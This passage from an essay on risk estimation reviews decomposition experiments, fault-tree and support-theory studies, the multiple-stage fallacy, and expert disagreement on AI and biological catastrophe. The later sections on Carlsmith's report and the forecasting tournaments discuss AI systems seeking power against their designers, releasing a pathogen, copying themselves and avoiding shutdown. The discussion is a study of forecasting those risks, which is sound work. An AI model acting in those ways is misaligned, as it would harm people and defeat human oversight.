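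Brown and Cox recommend choosing a defence that performs tolerably across all the probabilities that might be true. In the first example, that means preparing lightly for both plans, because expected deaths then never exceed 144,000. However, this choice adds 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker can learn nothing. Analysts can use this approach without agreeing on one set of numbers, but they must still agree on which attacks and which kinds of attacker knowledge to consider.

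Adaptation affects some steps of a threat chain more than others. Cells in a laboratory do not respond to a published risk assessment, so a measured success rate for growing them remains useful after defences change, provided the same kinds of people attempt it. The number of attempts, the choice of route and the chance that defences fail depend on what attackers and defenders learn about each other. Brown and Cox's objection applies most strongly to those parts of SaferAI's cyberattack models, which hold defences constant.

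## Experiments on splitting a judgement into parts

The chemical engineers could not check how often their pipe would break, and nobody can check an estimate of a rare attack against a long record. Psychologists have avoided this problem by asking people to estimate quantities with known values. Their experiments show when splitting an estimate into parts is more accurate than estimating directly, and some also show whether people who use the same parts agree more closely.

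### When parts beat a direct estimate

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly divided 151 students into two groups. One group answered questions directly, such as how many students had dropped out of American high schools in 1969. For that question, the other group estimated the US population, the share of people in education, the share of students who were in high school and the share of high school students who dropped out, and the researchers multiplied the answers. They measured error as a ratio, so an estimate of half or double the true value has an error of 2.

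Splitting a question into parts gave significantly better estimates in 9 of 13 comparisons and slightly worse ones in one. It helped especially on questions the students knew little about. Estimates of the number of American families were typically off by a factor of about 1.3 with either method. For the number of postcards that Philadelphia schools had sent to a radio contest, splitting reduced the typical error from a factor of 831 to 148 in one set of classes and from 351 to 185 in another. Despite this large improvement, the postcard estimates were still too inaccurate to be useful.

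Nineteen years later, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that the method often does harm. They put ten questions to 280 people. The "spread" columns in this table, calculated from their results, show the ratio of the 75th-percentile answer to the 25th-percentile answer.

| Question | Error, direct | Error, in parts | Spread, direct | Spread, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
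| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 | 10 | 140 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 | 42 | 55 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 | 200 | 2.3 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 | 23 | 71 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20 | 16 | 100 | 12 |
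| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 | 15 | 52 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17 | 10 | 100 | 29 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 46 | 6.9 | 2,000 | 7.8 |

The true answers to the first four questions are below 5,000, and those to the other six are above three million. Decomposition improved five of the six estimates of large numbers but only one of the four estimates of small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain for large numbers as roughly twentyfold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a typical improvement of about 3.4-fold. The figure of 1.9 for car accidents also looks too low, because the spread of those answers implies an average error of at least 2.7.

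Everyone in the decomposition group received the same parts, much as analysts would if a regulator gave them a standard threat chain. Their answers were closer together than the direct answers on five questions and further apart on the other five. On nine of the ten questions, the method that produced closer agreement also had the smaller error.

MacGregor and Armstrong argue that decomposition works only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and people do not err in the same direction on several parts. If two factors are each 20 per cent too high, their product is 44 per cent too high. In the question about Argentine immigrants, the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. People disagreed about each part as much as about the final answer, so multiplying the parts compounded their errors.

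Threat chains seem to suit the method in one respect, because their totals are extreme, unfamiliar numbers. But the experiments tested large counts, not tiny probabilities, and some parts of a threat chain are no easier to judge than the total. One example is willingness to attack, the weakest parameter in Righetti's model.

In *Divide and Conquer?* (1993), Henrion, Fischer and Mullin found little gain from decomposition, even though their participants reported that the components were easier to estimate than the whole. They asked participants for full probability distributions instead of single numbers, which is closer to what risk modellers ask of experts.

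Decomposition did little to correct overconfidence in MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment. People who answered directly expected 39 per cent of their answers to fall within a tenth of the truth, but only 11 per cent did. With decomposition, the figures were 33 and 9 per cent. Specialists can be overconfident too. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study in which seven leading engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it. A Monte Carlo simulation that uses such ranges as inputs will understate the uncertainty in the total.

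It is less clear who should choose the parts. In an additional test, Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 people who broke two problems down themselves with 11 who received a ready-made breakdown. Those who made their own did worse on both problems, but the differences were not significant.

### Branches missing from a fault tree

In all these experiments, multiplying the parts gave the correct answer if each part was correct. But a threat model may also leave out a cause or a route. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice such gaps, using a fault tree for a car that will not start. Its branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, mischief and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused.

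Some participants received a tree without the branches for starting, ignition and mischief. The instructions warned them that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility, so they should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems".

| Share of failures | Full tree (93 people) | Three branches removed (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
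| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting, ignition and mischief | 39.0% | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

The share assigned to "All other problems" should have risen to 46.8 per cent, but it reached only 14 per cent. Participants therefore moved about a sixth of the share from the missing branches there and spread the rest over the other branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the overall chance of a car failing to start was lower.

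Slovic and colleagues repeated the main test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. The mechanics' "other" category rose from 6 to 21.5 per cent, when it should have reached 44.1. They moved about 41 per cent of the missing share to "other", well over twice the proportion that the other participants moved, so Slovic and colleagues seem too harsh in calling them almost as insensitive as ordinary people. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes a later experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were also less biased but still did not adjust fully.

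Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: that missing causes do not come to mind, that the categories are ambiguous, and that people trust the tree they are given. The explanations suggest different remedies. Analysts could list their own causes before seeing anyone else's if the problem is that causes do not come to mind, but a standard list from a respected institution could make the problem worse if people already trust whatever tree they are given.

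In a threat model, the equivalent of "all other problems" is the leak term, which covers unlisted routes. An analyst who included one would probably set it too low, and several analysts who started from the same list could all make the same error.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. A description draws "support" from whatever evidence comes to mind, and the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

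P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s is the support for each. Naming the specific ways in which H could happen usually increases s(H), because it reminds people of forgotten possibilities or makes familiar ones more vivid. Naming the ways in which A could happen has the opposite effect on the judged probability of H.

Suppose an analyst must judge whether a criminal group will get into a company's network. Support for success is 2 and support for failure is 8, so the analyst answers 2/10, or 20 per cent. If the question mentions stolen passwords, software flaws and dishonest employees, support for success might rise to 4, and the answer becomes 4/12, or 33 per cent. If it instead lists the company's defences, support for failure might rise to 14, and the answer falls to 2/16, or 12.5 per cent. If the other steps in the chain stay the same, the overall estimate would differ by a factor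 of 2.7 between these two wordings, although the analyst has learned nothing new about the group or the company.

*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports the effect among doctors. The researchers asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two more diagnoses. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50 per cent. Those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities, a total of 69 per cent. The probability of gastroenteritis was 31 per cent with the short list and 16 per cent with the long one.

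In another test, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one possible outcome for the same heart attack patient. The average estimates were 14 per cent for death in hospital, 26 per cent for death after leaving hospital but within a year, 55 per cent for survival of between one and ten years, and 69 per cent for longer survival. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the estimates should have added up to 100 per cent, but they added up to 164. When 149 medical students were given only two outcomes, with half estimating the probability of survival in hospital and half the probability of death there, the average estimates added up to 99 per cent.

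The same thing could happen if an organisation asked a different specialist about each route to an attack. Each would concentrate on one route, and the sum of their estimates could be far too high even if they were all competent. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail.

Support theory predicts that the probabilities people give to a hypothesis and its opposite will add up to 100 per cent, as they did for the medical students. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals above and below that. In one earlier experiment, some people judged how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and others judged the reverse. The average answers added up to less than 100 per cent, presumably because both groups knew little that supported either claim. Few people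 know much about rare attacks, so extra detail may not always raise an estimate.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Listing more routes to an outcome tends to raise its estimated probability, while listing more steps on a single route can lower it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the second effect the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists many stages that must all occur, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them to get a very small number.

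His main example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of passing each of six stages, which multiplies to 1.6 per cent. After Trump had passed four of them, this reasoning implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74 per cent.

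Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes. People multiply probabilities that are not conditional on earlier stages, and even those who try to condition them rarely imagine how much their beliefs would change if the earlier stages had happened. They overlook other routes to the outcome. They also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, partly because they have learned to fear overconfidence.

The last mistake can have a large effect by itself. If ten steps each have a 99 per cent chance of success, the chain succeeds 90 per cent of the time. An analyst who never goes above 90 per cent for any step will put the total at 35 per cent. The same caution raises the estimate when an outcome can happen by many routes. Ten independent routes with a true probability of 0.1 per cent each give a total of 1 per cent, but an analyst who never goes below 1 per cent for any route will get 9.6 per cent.

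The Active Site trial is a measured example of the first mistake. Multiplying the internet group's average success rates greatly underestimated the share who completed all three core tasks.

Yudkowsky was most critical of Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that each of his probabilities was conditional on the earlier stages, as a footnote had explained. He said that he had considered other routes and found them negligible, and that he had wanted cryonics to work and so had no motive to add obstacles. He accepted that it is hard to imagine having seen the earlier stages succeed. His first version had also included so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75 per cent chance of failure, the reverse of the error in the car experiment.

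Kaufman objected more broadly that two examples cannot show that a method usually fails. Businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who pass each stage of a purchase, and he thought this worked much better than guessing the final share. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting competition, reported that its best forecasters split questions into stages all the time. Others objected that critics can use the name to dismiss any chain of steps without finding a mistake in it.

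Trump's victory does not prove that the 2 per cent estimate was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later and more cautious account, says that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance. It argues that the error was in the last two stages, because 50 per cent for each was too low for a candidate who had already passed the first four. Silver could have given the early stages lower probabilities and the late stages higher ones without changing the overall estimate.

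Kaufman is right that multiplying the probabilities of stages is not itself a fallacy, because the product is correct whenever the conditional probabilities are. Yudkowsky identified reasons those probabilities may be too low, but neither writer measured how often that happens. An analyst can at least check for this by asking how likely the remaining steps would seem if an attacker had visibly completed the earlier ones.

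### One chain, many reviewers

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* became a test of estimating risk through a fixed sequence of steps. He argued that AI systems might gain power over humanity against their designers' wishes, and estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 from the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
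|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
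| That loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The reviewers worked from the same list of premises, but their totals differed by a factor of almost four million, from 0.00002 per cent (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77 per cent (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

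Carlsmith gave 40 per cent each to the premises that safe systems are much harder to build and that power-seeking would grow into a permanent loss of control. Even if the other four premises were certain, these two estimates would limit the total to 16 per cent. A reviewer with a total above 16 per cent must therefore give at least one of the two a higher probability than he does, and a reviewer above 40 per cent must do so for both. But a very low probability for any one of the six premises is enough to make the total very low.

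The reviewers' answers also tended to rise and fall together. For example, those who thought safe systems were hard to build tended to expect power-seeking to end in a loss of control. Differences in the same direction don't cancel out when the estimates are multiplied, so a threefold difference on each of six premises becomes a 729-fold difference in the final estimate.

This pattern suggests that a general outlook, such as how far someone expects institutions to resist commercial pressure, affected several answers at once. If so, a study of any one premise would miss part of the cause of the disagreement. But the study could also reduce the disagreement by more than that premise's share if its result changed people's general outlook.

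Soares objected to the structure itself because he thought a long series of conditions made catastrophe look less likely than it was. He combined several premises instead of estimating all six. He also thought the burden of proof should fall on those who expected things to go well. An analyst could write the case for survival as a chain too, with a step for each problem that people must solve in time. Giving each step a moderate probability would then make survival look unlikely.

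### Whether discussion closes the gap

Discussion might produce agreement where written premises do not. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They made individual forecasts, exchanged arguments in teams and wrote down the best case for high and low estimates.

The two groups remained far apart on the largest risks. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38 per cent for human extinction from AI by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 per cent. For extinction from natural or engineered diseases, Bridget Williams and the institute report a median of 0.012 per cent among superforecasters and 1.01 per cent among specialists in biological risk, about 84 times as high.

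The figures for extinction from disease cannot show whether debate works on that question. To avoid spreading dangerous ideas, the organisers asked about it only in surveys before and after the tournament, and participants did not explain their answers. Only 7 of the 14 biological specialists completed the second survey. The institute also recruited some experts through organisations concerned with existential risk, so those experts were probably more worried than most in their field.

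The two groups gave fairly similar answers about specific dangers, such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups had not connected their overall estimates with their estimates of specific dangers. Alternatively, the specialists may have been thinking of a danger that no question covered, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own. If so, the disagreement was about the equivalent of the "all other problems" branch, and more discussion of the listed dangers would not have reduced it.

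In their written arguments, the teams also differed over which events to count. Some forecasters counted only confirmed and successful uses of biological weapons, while others wanted to include attempts, or cases in which someone would have used a weapon if they could have got one. Most chose the narrowest count, which gave a historical rate of zero for nearly every question about such weapons. For natural epidemics that kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years, the teams usually cited a yearly rate of 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, depending on which centuries they included.

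A smaller study, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a test of their dispute together. It asked 22 people with opposing views of AI risk to find questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds. At the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent and the sceptical group's was 0.12 per cent. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

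One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would show that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only 1 point on average. One answer could still change people's minds considerably, but the average also includes the answer they thought more likely, which would change their minds little.

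The groups were much closer when the institute asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40, so changing the question reduced the ratio between the medians from 167 to 1.3. Many sceptics therefore accepted that AI could eventually do great harm, but expected it to take longer or to fall short of an existential catastrophe.

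By 2025 the institute could score some of the tournament's short-term forecasts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, but they were about equally accurate across all the questions settled by then. Those scores give little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction by 2100.
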